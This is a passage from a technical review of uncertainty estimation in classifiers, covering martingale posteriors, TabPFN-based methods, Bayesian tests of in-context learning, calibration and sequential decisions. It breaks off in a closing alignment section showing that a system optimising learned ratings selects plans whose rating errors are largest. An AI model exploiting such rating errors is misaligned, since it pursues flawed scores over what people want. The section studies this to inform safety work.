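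Predictive resampling draws complete new patients from a model with independent normal noise in every measurement. If the noise has a variance of 1, the averages end up with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in every direction. This extra variation comes from the assumed noise model, and a classifier that samples only labels has no equivalent source. In a linear classifier, each gradient step moves the weights along the labelled input. Training on labels sampled at the training inputs therefore leaves the weights unchanged in the same directions as reweighting does.

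The other example is the rare group that is missing from most of the parametric bootstrap's simulated datasets. Whenever it is missing, a slightly regularised model gives the same default estimate of the group's average measurement.

The nonparametric bootstrap would do no better here. If the real data include no member of the group, neither does any resample. If they include one, 37% of resamples omit it and the rest only repeat its measurement. Wang and Holmes call both examples oversimplified and note that random starting weights may narrow the gap in real networks.

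### Refitting once for every possible label

Conditional normalised maximum likelihood also retrains a classifier on labels that nobody observed, but it involves no random draws. Zhou (2020), in *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood*, describes the procedure for a new input x:

1. Add x to the training data with the first possible label and refit the model.
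2. Record the probability that the refitted model gives to this label.
3. Repeat both steps for every other label, always starting from the original data.
4. Divide the recorded probabilities by their sum.

With θ̂_y for the parameters fitted after adding label y, the result is

p(y | x) = p(y | x, θ̂_y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x, θ̂_y′)

With six cats and two dogs, adding a cat gives "cat" a probability of 7/9, and adding a dog gives "dog" a probability of 3/9. Dividing each by their sum, 10/9, gives 0.7 and 0.3, which is the posterior predictive under a uniform prior. Eight cats and no dogs give 0.9 and 0.1, so the method still works when the spread from sampled labels would be zero.

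The result is a single probability for each class, not a distribution over class probabilities. The hospital and the clinic both get 0.5 for a new scan, but the sum in step 4 is 1.0001 for the hospital and 1.33 for the clinic. The logarithm of this sum is the regret, the extra log loss compared with a model refitted on the correct label. The method minimizes the worst-case regret over all labels.

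It also captures the uncertainty about a scan with a marker but no displacement. An unregularised model can fit either label for that scan without changing its predictions for the training data, so each label gets a probability of 0.5. But a deep network can fit almost any label to almost any input, which would make nearly every prediction uniform. Zhou therefore adds regularisation to exclude implausible fits.

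Refitting a large network for every label of every new input also takes too much computation, since even brief fine-tuning could take several minutes per input. Zhou's amortised version replaces the training data with an approximate posterior over the weights, so a few gradient steps per label are usually enough. On CIFAR-10, this version was underconfident on ordinary test images but better calibrated than Bayesian averaging on strongly corrupted ones.

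## Networks that take in sampled labels as context instead of retraining

Some networks take labelled examples as part of their input, so they can learn from a new label without a training step. Adding a sampled label only makes the input one example longer. The weights stay fixed, so there is no need to choose a step size or to separate the effect of the labels from that of random starting weights. But such a network isn't guaranteed to update its predictions as a Bayesian would, and much of the research on these networks deals with that problem.

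### Prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network takes in a whole labelled dataset and one unlabelled input, and returns class probabilities for that input in a single pass. Its developers train it on simulated data:

1. Draw a random rule for generating data from a large family of rules.
2. Simulate a small dataset from that rule and hide some of the labels.
3. Let the network predict the hidden labels from the visible examples.
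4. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss, and start again with a new rule.

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) explain in *TabMGP* why this leads to Bayesian predictions. With the family of rules as the prior, the posterior predictive has the lowest average log loss on such tasks, so a perfectly trained network would return it.

Suppose the simulated datasets contain identical pictures, and each dataset's true share of cats is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After six "cat" labels and two "dog" labels, the ideal network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. A sampled "cat" raises this to 8/11 and a sampled "dog" lowers it to 7/11, so the expected probability is still 0.7. Over many long runs, the final probabilities would follow the Beta(7,3) posterior. The runs would still vary if the original labels were eight cats and no dogs, because the network would give "dog" a probability of 0.1.

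The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which works on tables such as patient records with one row per patient. Its simulated training data come from a wide range of rules, including random neural networks and causal models.

### TabMGP step by step

TabMGP uses TabPFN to generate the imagined data:

1. Start with the n real rows.
2. Pick an input at random from the rows collected so far.
3. Give TabPFN all these rows as context and draw a label from its class probabilities for that input.
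4. Add the input and its label to the table, and repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 500 times.
5. Fit a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to the real and imagined rows together and record its coefficients.
6. Carry out 100 such runs.

The result is a distribution over the coefficients, which shows, for example, how strongly the data support an effect of age on the odds of a disease. TabPFN supplies the labels, and the logistic regression only summarises them. To get the spread of one patient's class probability, one could record TabPFN's prediction for that patient at the end of each run.

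Ng and colleagues tested the method on 14 classification and 16 regression tasks, drawing 100 datasets for each task. They counted how often a 95% region for all coefficients together contained the true values. For real data, they treated the coefficients fitted to the complete dataset as the true values.

### Coverage in classification

In the table, size is the sum of the coefficients' variances, so halving it narrows a typical interval by about 30%. Each figure is an average over the tasks in its group.

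| Method | Coverage, simulated (4 tasks) | Size | Coverage, real, two classes (8 tasks) | Size | Coverage, real, more classes (2 tasks) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMGP | 84% | 1.5 | 97% | 2.1 | 95% | 11.1 |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 85% | 2.4 | 97% | 3.8 | 74% | 32.4 |
| Copula updates | 100% | 2.9 | 100% | 13.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Normal approximation | 98% | 1.7 | 99% | 2.8 | 90% | 22.7 |
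| Bayesian posterior | 56% | 0.9 | 87% | 1.4 | 21% | 11.7 |

The copula method is an older martingale posterior with a hand-designed update rule. The normal approximation centres a normal distribution on the best fit and takes its width from the curvature of the loss.

TabMGP does best on the real data, where its regions are smaller than those of the Bayesian bootstrap on every task. On the simulated data its regions are too small, and the normal approximation is clearly better. Stopping the sampling early may explain much of this. The simulated datasets have 100 rows, so by the urn formula 500 sampled labels produce only 500/600, or 83%, of the limiting variance. For 11 normally distributed coefficients, that alone would lower the coverage of a 95% region to about 87%.

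The Bayesian posterior's poor coverage is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general, because this baseline uses the data twice. Its prior is the normal approximation, which comes from the same data as the likelihood, so combining the two roughly halves the variance. A prior chosen independently of the data would not have this effect.

### Coverage in regression, and cost

In regression, TabMGP's coverage was almost 100% on seven simulated tasks and 96% on nine real ones, with average region sizes of 0.43 and 0.24. The Bayesian bootstrap's coverage was 57% and 81%, with sizes of 0.08 and 0.16. The simulated datasets had 20 rows, too few for resampling to show how much the coefficients could vary. The normal approximation covered the truth at least 99% of the time on average, but its regions were two to three times as large as TabMGP's. The twice-informed Bayesian posterior did better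 than in classification, with coverage of almost 100% and 92%.

TabMGP avoids retraining but still takes a lot of computation, since every sampled label requires a new pass through the growing table. One run took about 70 seconds for classification and 200 seconds for regression. Run in sequence, the 100 runs for one dataset would take about two hours for classification and five and a half hours for regression, though they can run in parallel. Sampling the Bayesian posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler took less than a minute.

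A network can also generate all the imagined examples in one pass. In *Federated Martingale Posterior Sampling*, Zhang, Zecchin and colleagues (2026) do this with a set transformer, a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, and then fit a classifier to the real and imagined examples. On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions had a calibration error of 3.4%, compared with 5.9% for a Bayesian network and 7.3% for a single ordinary network. These scores give little information about the width of the spread.

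### Testing whether predictions drift

TabPFN ignores the order of the rows, as a Bayesian would for exchangeable data. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this doesn't make its predictions a martingale. For example, a rule that squares the counts before computing the share also ignores order. Given six cats and two dogs, it assigns "cat" a probability of 36/40 = 0.9. A sampled "cat" changes this to 49/53 and a sampled "dog" to 36/45. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.912, so sampling from the rule raises its confidence in "cat" on average.

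In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a test for such drift in language models, which can also learn from examples in their input. In their example, a drug trial has data on 50 of 100 patients, and a language model fills in the rest. If the average prediction over many such runs differs from the prediction based on the 50 real patients alone, the model has drawn a conclusion from data it made up. They call this an introspective hallucination.

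For coin tosses, the test works as follows:

1. Put 50 real tosses in the prompt.
2. Let the model continue with tosses of its own, and repeat this many times.
3. Check that the average share of heads is the same early and late in the continuations.
4. Check that a sampled head makes later heads more likely by the same amount, whether the later toss comes next or many places further on.
5. Compare any deviations with those of a Bayesian model sampled in the same way.

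Most of the models stayed within the Bayesian range for continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent with 100 tosses. Some increase is expected, since a model with a 1% chance of deviating at each toss would deviate in 22% of the short continuations and 63% of the long ones. But with numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even when the continuation was only half as long as the real data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

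Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the spread shrinks as the prompt contains more real tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank more slowly than a Bayesian posterior, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian posterior. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

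### Later results on language models

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that violations matter only to the extent that they worsen predictions. After 256 binary symbols, two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction worse than the Bayesian posterior predictive. Their predictions were also closer to the posterior predictive than to the plug-in predictive, especially in short sequences, where the plug-in predictive gives unseen symbols zero probability.

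This is reassuring for prediction but not for estimating the posterior's spread. If both symbols are equally likely, a loss of 0.020 bits corresponds to an error of about 0.08 in the predicted probability, and 0.011 bits to an error of about 0.06. The posterior standard deviation after 256 symbols is only 0.03, so errors of this size could easily obscure it. Chlon and colleagues did not feed the models' own samples back to them, so their results don't contradict those of Falck and colleagues.

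Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping each model's own earlier answers in its context. In one example from Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Drift was smaller when the prompt already contained a few answers that the model had given independently to the question alone.

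The table shows Llama's results on the CommonsenseQA, AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU question sets. The section on training below describes the fine-tuned version.

| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, ARC | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, ARC | Calibration error, TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 24.6% |
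| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 12.7% | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Repeated, five seed answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% | 19.7% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 6.7% | 8.5% | 15.7% |

Without seed answers, repetition cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 78% to 50%, so probabilities can stop drifting and still be much worse than they were at the start. With seed answers, accuracy recovered, but calibration improved on one set of questions, worsened on another and hardly changed on the third. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift doesn't ensure good calibration.

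All the language models in these tests are either small or several years old, so today's strongest models may behave differently.

### A guaranteed martingale after the first prediction

Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid the problem of drift by running the network only once. It supplies the starting prediction for a given input, and a fixed formula then updates that prediction after each sampled label. If P is the current probability that the label is at most y, the update is

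new P = (1 − α) P + α H

where α is the step size and H is a smoothed step at the sampled label. Averaged over all labels that P could produce, H equals P, so the predictions are exactly a martingale. With almost no smoothing, the update is like adding a ball to an urn. For two classes, it would move the class probability p by α(label − p).

The step size shrinks more slowly than in the urn. With i examples so far and d features per example, it is proportional to

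1 / (i + 1)^β, with β = 1/2 + 2/(1.1d + 4)

The urn corresponds to β = 1, where doubling the data reduces the standard deviation by 29%. With ten features, β is 0.63 and doubling the data reduces it by only 9%. Nagler and Rügamer justify the slower reduction on the grounds that an unknown function of many features is hard to estimate, since few training examples lie close to any given input. They also enlarge the steps to make up for stopping early. Without this correction, intervals from 200 real examples and 1,000 sampled labels would be almost 40% too narrow.

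They tested the method only on regression problems. On each of eight real datasets, they trained on a fifth of the data and constructed 90% intervals for the 90th percentile of the outcome. They used TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL. The figures are averages over the datasets.

| Network and method | Coverage | Width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, martingale updates | 89% | 1.38 | 10 |
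| TabPFN, bootstrap | 73% | 0.82 | 44 |
| TabICL, martingale updates | 85% | 1.47 | 10 |
| TabICL, bootstrap | 58% | 0.65 | 43 |

The martingale updates have much better coverage than the bootstrap. They also take about a quarter of the time, because the bootstrap runs the network again for each of its 50 resamples. The true values are unknown for these datasets, so Nagler and Rügamer substituted the predictions of a second network of the same type, given the other four fifths of the data. This comparison would miss any error that both networks share. In simulations with known values, coverage was also approximately correct, though it fell to about 80% in some cases with only 50 examples.

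### Whether the martingale has to be exact

Ng and colleagues keep using TabPFN after the first prediction, even though they found signs that its predictions drift. On a simulated dataset of 100 rows, they compared TabPFN's prediction with its average prediction after one more sampled label, and added up the differences over 1,000 steps. The sum should level off if the drift is harmless, but it appeared to keep growing. They say the late differences are too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

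The TabMGP paper argues that an exact martingale is sufficient but not necessary for the runs to converge. Instead of giving a proof, it checks that the fitted coefficients settle and that the regions have good coverage and shrink as real data are added. Settling is weak evidence, because a classifier trained on its own most likely labels also settles, at a probability of 1. The main evidence for TabMGP is therefore its good coverage on the real datasets.

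An exact martingale doesn't guarantee good coverage either. When Nagler and Rügamer set β to 1, the updates were still a martingale, but the intervals contained the true value far too rarely. The spread in their formula depends only on the starting prediction, the number of examples and the number of features, so it doesn't account for where the training examples lie. If a network trained on adults' scans gave a child's scan and an adult's scan the same class probabilities, both would get the same spread.

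TabMGP seems more promising for telling such cases apart, because a sampled label can change TabPFN's predictions more where the context contains few similar examples. Nagler and Rügamer's method is much faster and cannot drift, so it is attractive when intervals only need to be right on average across inputs.

### Training a network not to drift

A network can also learn to satisfy the martingale condition. Kim and colleagues fine-tune a language model so that its average prediction for an early answer matches its average prediction for a later one, up to six answers ahead. They use the later prediction as a fixed target, so training changes only the early one. This greatly reduced drift on all three sets of questions, and with five seed answers in the prompt, calibration was better than for a direct answer. But the target may be wrong, so the model can become consistent without becoming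 more accurate.

Gögl, Xing and Yau (2026), in *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning*, apply the condition to missing features instead of missing labels. For example, a hospital may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and update it when laboratory results arrive. If the estimate is 0.30 now, the average estimate after the results should also be 0.30. They add a penalty for any gap between the two:

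(u − average of v)²

where u is the present prediction and v the prediction once more is known.

Replacing the average with a single simulated v would be a mistake, as the urn with six cats and two dogs shows. There u is 0.75 and v is 7/9 or 6/9, so (u − v)² averages 0.0023 even though the urn is an exact martingale. A network could lower this penalty by ignoring new labels, which would remove the very spread one wants to measure. Gögl and colleagues instead draw two independent values and use

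(u − v₁)(u − v₂)

Its average is exactly the squared gap, which is zero for the urn. The penalty must be combined with an ordinary training loss, because a network that always gives the same prediction also incurs no penalty. They report better robustness and calibration with incomplete data. The same estimator should work for sampled labels.

### Feeding back a single answer

If a network's predictions are exchangeable, a single added label is enough to calculate the variance of a class probability. *Experts Don't Cheat* derives the formula

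variance = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

where p(y | y) is the probability of label y after the network has already seen one label y for the same input. For six cats and two dogs, this is 0.75 × (7/9 − 6/8) = 0.0208, exactly the variance of the urn after unlimited draws. The formula works because the probability of drawing the same label twice is the average of the squared class probability.

Two passes through the network could thus replace hundreds of runs, but the calculation is sensitive to small errors. For the hospital with 10,000 scans, the correct standard deviation is 0.005, but the formula would give 0.023 if the network's second prediction were too high by 0.001.

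*Experts Don't Cheat* makes the second prediction more reliable by training on pairs of real labels, such as two people's independent answers for the same image. The network predicts the first label, then takes it as an extra input to predict the second. The first label improves the second prediction only if the network is uncertain about the class probabilities. If its predictions for pairs are calibrated, the variance calculated from them equals the average squared error of its class probabilities. Sampling both labels from a fitted classifier would not work, because they would be independent given the input and the network would learn a variance of zero.

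The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 images that more than 50 people each had labelled, so they knew approximately the true share of each label. All figures here are summed over the classes. An ensemble of eight networks estimated a variance of 0.014, but its squared error was 0.053. The best network trained on pairs estimated 0.054, with an error of 0.052. In a harder version with scrambled images and extra classes, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its error rose to 0.148. The pair-trained network estimated 0.153, with an error of 0.150. Real second labels evidently reveal errors that all members of an ensemble share, at least on images like those used in training.

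The method also works for text. A small language model was trained on pairs of random true statements about the digits of π and learned to generate such statements. Dividing p(y), the model's probability for a statement, by p(y | y), its probability for the same statement after seeing it once, gives a score that should be 1 when p(y) is exactly right. Keeping only statements with scores near 1 left no more false statements than other common filters did, and often fewer. Some malformed statements had scores of 10,000 or more, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

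*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) uses a similar test without paired training labels. The test adds a possible answer to the prompt, along with a copy of the question, and checks whether that answer becomes more likely. In an artificial task, a small model adopted the supplied answer, right or wrong, if the question had a fixed answer that the model hadn't learned, but ignored the supplied answer if the true answer was random. The model could learn this difference because its training prompts sometimes repeated a question along with its answer. A language model without such training might copy any answer in its prompt, which would make random outcomes look like gaps in its knowledge.

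## What the spread says about trusting a prediction

Whether a classifier learns from sampled labels through retraining or through its context, the spread directly measures how well the data determine the class probability, and only if the model is right. People may also take a narrow spread to mean that this probability is close to the true frequency or that the predicted class is correct, but the spread doesn't directly measure either.

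### How the three claims come apart

Suppose the city hospital's network gives a scan a 0.8 probability of needing a cast, based on 1,000 similar scans. Nearly all retrained copies give a probability between 0.77 and 0.82. But the scans date from years when the hospital put a cast on almost every doubtful fracture, and by today's standards only 60% of these patients need one. The spread is narrow because the data determine the probability well, but that probability is 0.2 too high. More scans from the same years would narrow the spread without moving it towards 0.6. Retraining can't reveal the error, because the copies learn from labels sampled from the network's own predictions, which already contain it.

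If 80% is the correct frequency, the predicted class, "cast", is still wrong for one patient in five, no matter how narrow the interval is.

The predicted class can be right even when the spread is wide. If the copies' probabilities for a cast range from 0.6 to 0.99, they all still predict a cast.

### Coverage on simulated data

Coverage tests whether the intervals contain the true class probability as often as they should. This requires known probabilities, which a simulation can provide:

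1. Choose a true class probability for every input.
2. Draw a training set of labels from these probabilities.
3. Train the network, retrain the copies and compute a 95% interval for each test input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count how often the intervals contain the true probability.

The table gives the exact coverage for eight identical pictures, using the ordinary urn and one that starts with an extra ball of each colour. The extra balls are equivalent to a uniform prior.

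| True share of cats | Coverage of the urn's 95% interval | Coverage with an extra ball of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 94% |

When the true share is 0.95, two thirds of the datasets contain only cats. For those datasets, the ordinary urn has no spread, so its interval misses the true share. A test that used only a true share of 0.5 would not have revealed this problem.

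Average coverage can hide such failures. If intervals cover the truth for 99% of adults' scans but only 55% of children's, and one scan in eleven is a child's, the average is still 95%. Heiss and colleagues also note that, for sets of predicted labels, coverage at every input guarantees coverage on average, but not the reverse. It also matters which quantity the intervals are meant to cover. Ng and colleagues, for example, report TabMGP's coverage for regression coefficients, not class probabilities.

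Good coverage in a simulation doesn't guarantee good coverage on real data, because whoever runs the simulation chooses the true probabilities. Using a trained network's own probabilities makes the test particularly easy, since a network of the same design can represent them exactly. Whoever runs the test should also report the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability.

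### Images labelled by many people

Real images can replace the simulation if enough people label each one. CIFAR-10H, the dataset used to test the networks trained on pairs of labels, has enough labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Ahdritz and colleagues and *Experts Don't Cheat* both use half of these images to fit or adjust their models and the other half for testing.

Even with 50 labels per image, the observed share of each label has a noticeable error. If the true share of "cat" labels is 0.8, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.057. Suppose a network's spread is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its 95% interval will contain the observed share only about half the time, so a test that expects 95% coverage would reject a correct method. A fairer test is to draw 50 labels from each copy's class probabilities and check whether the observed share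 falls within the range of the simulated shares.

The test also measures agreement with the people who labelled the images, who may share a mistake or misunderstand the task. Ahdritz and colleagues mention a picture of a cat held by a person, which doesn't seem ambiguous but divided the annotators. A network trained on CIFAR-10's original labels, one per image, may not match the annotators' labels simply because the original labels come from a different process. Nobody appears to have tested retraining on sampled labels with CIFAR-10H.

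### Log loss and calibration

Most studies score the averaged prediction, which requires only one label per input. Good calibration is evidence that the probabilities match the true frequencies on average, but not that each input's probability is correct. Log loss penalises a network that gives the same probability to inputs with different true probabilities, but the best achievable log loss is usually unknown.

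Neither score can test the width of the spread, because both are calculated from the copies' average prediction. Two copies that both give 0.8 have the same average as two copies that give 0.6 and 1.

### Abstaining when the copies disagree

A more practical test lets the classifier abstain on the inputs where its copies disagree most, then checks whether it makes fewer errors on the rest. A correct spread may fail this test. Suppose half of all scans are well-understood toss-ups, with a narrow spread around 0.5, and the other half have a wide spread that averages 0.9. If the averages are right, the overall error rate is 30%. Abstaining on the scans with a wide spread raises it to 50%, while abstaining on the toss-ups lowers it to 10%.

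Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that it is best to abstain first on the inputs with the highest expected loss. When the goal is to reduce errors, the expected loss is one minus the averaged probability of the predicted class, so the spread does not separately affect the order. They confirmed this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on data on forest cover types. The result assumes that the averaged probabilities are accurate.

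The spread may help to find inputs for which the averaged probability is miscalibrated. Among scans with an averaged probability of 0.8, the error rate should be 20% whether the spread is narrow or wide. If the scans with a wide spread have an error rate of 35%, the average is overconfident for them, and abstaining on them is sensible. This doesn't show that the intervals have the right width, because doubling every interval would leave the scans ranked in the same order by spread.

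### Two scans with the same probability

Suppose a classifier gives two patients the same 0.8 probability of needing a cast. The first patient's scan resembles 1,000 earlier scans, from patients of whom 800 needed a cast. The second patient's scan resembles only five, from patients of whom four did. An unneeded cast costs 300 euros. Leaving out a needed one costs 100 euros, because the patient can come back for it. The expected cost is therefore 0.2 × 300 = 60 euros with a cast and 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros without one. A cast has the lower expected cost whenever the probability is above 0.75.

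The table uses the urn's distributions for the two scans, Beta(800,200) and Beta(4,1).

| | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Expected cost with a cast | 60 | 60 |
| Expected cost without a cast | 80 | 80 |
| Value of learning the true class probability | 0 | 19 |
| Value of one more label from a similar patient, for each later patient | 0 | 6.7 |
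| Value of learning whether this patient needs a cast | 60 | 60 |

If the doctor has to decide immediately, both patients should get a cast. The expected loss depends on the average class probability, which is 0.8 for both, and not on the width of the interval.

The interval matters when the hospital can learn more about the class probability. One more label from a patient like the second would change the probability to either 5/6 or 4/6. The change to 4/6 has probability 0.2 and would make it better not to use a cast, saving 33 euros on each later patient. The label is therefore worth 6.7 euros per later patient, or about 670 euros if the hospital expects 100 such patients. For the first scan, one more label would change the probability by at most 0.001, which is too little to affect the decision.

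Whether to defer to a person depends on what that person knows. A specialist who can tell from an examination whether a patient needs a cast saves 60 euros on average for each of the two patients. If the examination costs 40 euros, it is worth doing for both. A specialist who knows only how often such fractures need a cast saves 19 euros for the second patient and almost nothing for the first. At a fee of 15 euros, this specialist is worth asking only about the second patient.

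A wide interval matters less if most of it falls on one side of the decision threshold. If each kind of mistake costs 100 euros, the threshold is 0.5, and learning the second scan's true class probability is worth only 1.25 euros.

Planning for a group is different, because an error in the class probability affects all the members together. Among 100 patients like the first, the number who don't need a cast has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. For 100 patients like the second, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 17. A hospital that orders casts in advance therefore needs a larger reserve for the second group.

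### The best measure depends on the task

Hofman and colleagues also compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty: mutual information, the variance of the class probabilities summed over the classes, and the average reduction in the error rate from learning which copy is right. If two copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the third measure is zero, because both predict a cat. If they give 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the prediction is a cat, with an expected error rate of 40%. Learning which copy is right would lower the expected error rate to 20%, the average of 10% and 30%, so the measure is 0.2. The third measure is also the value of learning the true class probability in the cast example when both mistakes are equally bad.

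One test used networks trained on CIFAR-10 to check how well each measure distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those of other datasets. The table gives the results for a deep ensemble as the probability that a random image from another dataset gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image.

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Variance | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
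| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information works best, but only slightly better than the variance. The reduction in error does much worse because it is unaffected by disagreement that leaves the predicted class unchanged.

The same property is an advantage in active learning, which repeatedly collects labels for the inputs the classifier is most uncertain about. On handwritten digits and several sets of medical images, choosing inputs by the reduction in error led to the fewest mistakes for a given number of labels. Hofman and colleagues explain that a new label is most useful where the copies disagree about the class itself. This could change if some mistakes are worse than others, as in the cast example, where probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 call for different actions.

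These experiments used deep ensembles, random dropout and the Laplace approximation, not sampled labels. Hofman and colleagues warn that a poor approximation to the posterior reduces the benefit of choosing the right measure. They also warn that the ranking for unfamiliar images may depend on how those images differ from the training data.

### Adjusting both kinds of uncertainty

If the spread has the wrong size, held-out data may help to correct it. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, adjusts an existing set of copies with two constants. If f_m is the vector of logits from copy m and f̄ is the average over the copies, the new prediction is

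average over m of softmax((f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)) / c₁)

The constant c₁ is a temperature that makes every copy more or less confident, so it mainly affects aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ moves the copies' logits further apart or closer together, which mainly affects epistemic uncertainty. JUCAL chooses the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on held-out data.

For example, suppose two copies have "cat" logits of 1 and 3, with the "dog" logit fixed at zero. Their "cat" probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, which average to 0.84. Setting c₂ to 2 changes the logits to 0 and 4, which lowers the average to 0.74. If both copies have a "cat" logit of 2, the average stays at 0.88 whatever c₂ is. JUCAL can therefore make predictions less confident where the copies disagree without changing them where the copies agree, which ordinary temperature scaling of the average can't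 do.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, using ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. The table shows the log loss on test data.

| Task | 5 models, unadjusted | 5 models, temperature scaling | 5 models, JUCAL | 50 models, temperature scaling | 50 models, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
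| News | 0.168 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

JUCAL was better than temperature scaling on every task. With five models, it also beat temperature scaling with 50 models on four of the six tasks, using roughly a tenth of the computation per prediction. It can also improve abstention, because it changes which inputs look most uncertain. Averaged over all abstention rates, the five-model ensemble's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 92.4% on SetFit and stayed at 98.6% on IMDB.

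The estimates also changed as expected with more data. When the models had the full training data instead of a tenth of it, JUCAL's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks with 50 models and on five of six with five models. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty did not consistently fall.

These results are strong evidence of better predictions, but weaker evidence that the spread has the right width. JUCAL sets c₂ to minimize the log loss of the averaged prediction, so it may widen the spread merely to correct an overconfident average. It also applies the same two constants to every input, including inputs unlike the held-out data.

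JUCAL would be easy to apply to copies retrained on sampled labels, though nobody seems to have tried it. A c₂ below 1 might help with the exploded spread on MNIST. JUCAL can't repair a collapsed spread, because copies with identical logits stay identical.

### Choosing actions one after another

Uncertainty estimates can be especially useful when a system learns only from the actions it takes. A recommender that never shows a video gets no data on whether people would like it. Thompson sampling is a common solution. The system draws one set of parameters from the posterior, takes the action that looks best under those parameters, and updates the posterior on the result. Actions with uncertain rewards look best in some draws, so the system sometimes tries them.

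Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making*, draw a reward for each action from the network's prediction instead of drawing parameters. The network then learns from the real reward of the chosen action. Like martingale posteriors, the method starts from predictions, but it never retrains on sampled labels. Its updates resemble those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The method keeps a detailed estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer and a compressed one for the other layers.

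An earlier version of the paper, *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), describes three groups of experiments. In the first, the network saw each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once. When it learned the correct digit after every guess, all methods had similar accuracy, including those that didn't estimate uncertainty. In a harder version, where it learned only whether its guess was right, the three variants of the new method collected the most reward over ten runs. Part of their advantage may come from the updates themselves, because Thompson sampling with a simpler estimate of the last layer's uncertainty was among the worst methods.

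The second experiment used records from a video service where users' behaviour changed over time. At each step, the system chose one of ten videos, and its reward depended on how much of the video the user had watched. The main variant had the highest average daily reward and the second-shortest running time. The third group of experiments searched for the maximum of unknown functions with 2 to 200 inputs. A competing method that repeatedly retrained on all past data found better solutions overall but took longer. Duran-Martin and colleagues report that their method is 10 to 100 times faster than classical Thompson sampling and makes comparable or better decisions.

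One drawback of drawing rewards instead of parameters is that the drawn rewards can include aleatoric noise. Suppose two actions have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, both known exactly, and each reward varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Thompson sampling would always choose the better action, but drawing full rewards would choose the worse one 44% of the time, even though there is nothing left to learn. Setting the noise to zero avoided this problem for the unknown functions. High rewards show that the uncertainty estimates are useful for choosing actions, but not that their intervals have the right coverage.

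### Error bars on a learned judgement

One proposal in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, is to train a network on people's ratings of how good situations are, then put error bars on its ratings of new situations. The error bars could show when a situation is too unfamiliar for the network's rating to be reliable, and which situations people should rate next. They could also correct for the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate among several options to be too high.

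A system that searches for the highest rating also selects for errors in the ratings and the error bars. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that all have a true value of zero. The ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 for 990 of the plans and 3 for the other ten. A cautious system might subtract two error bars from each rating before it chooses.

| How the system chooses | How often it chooses one of the ten plans |
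|---|---|
| Highest rating | 78% |
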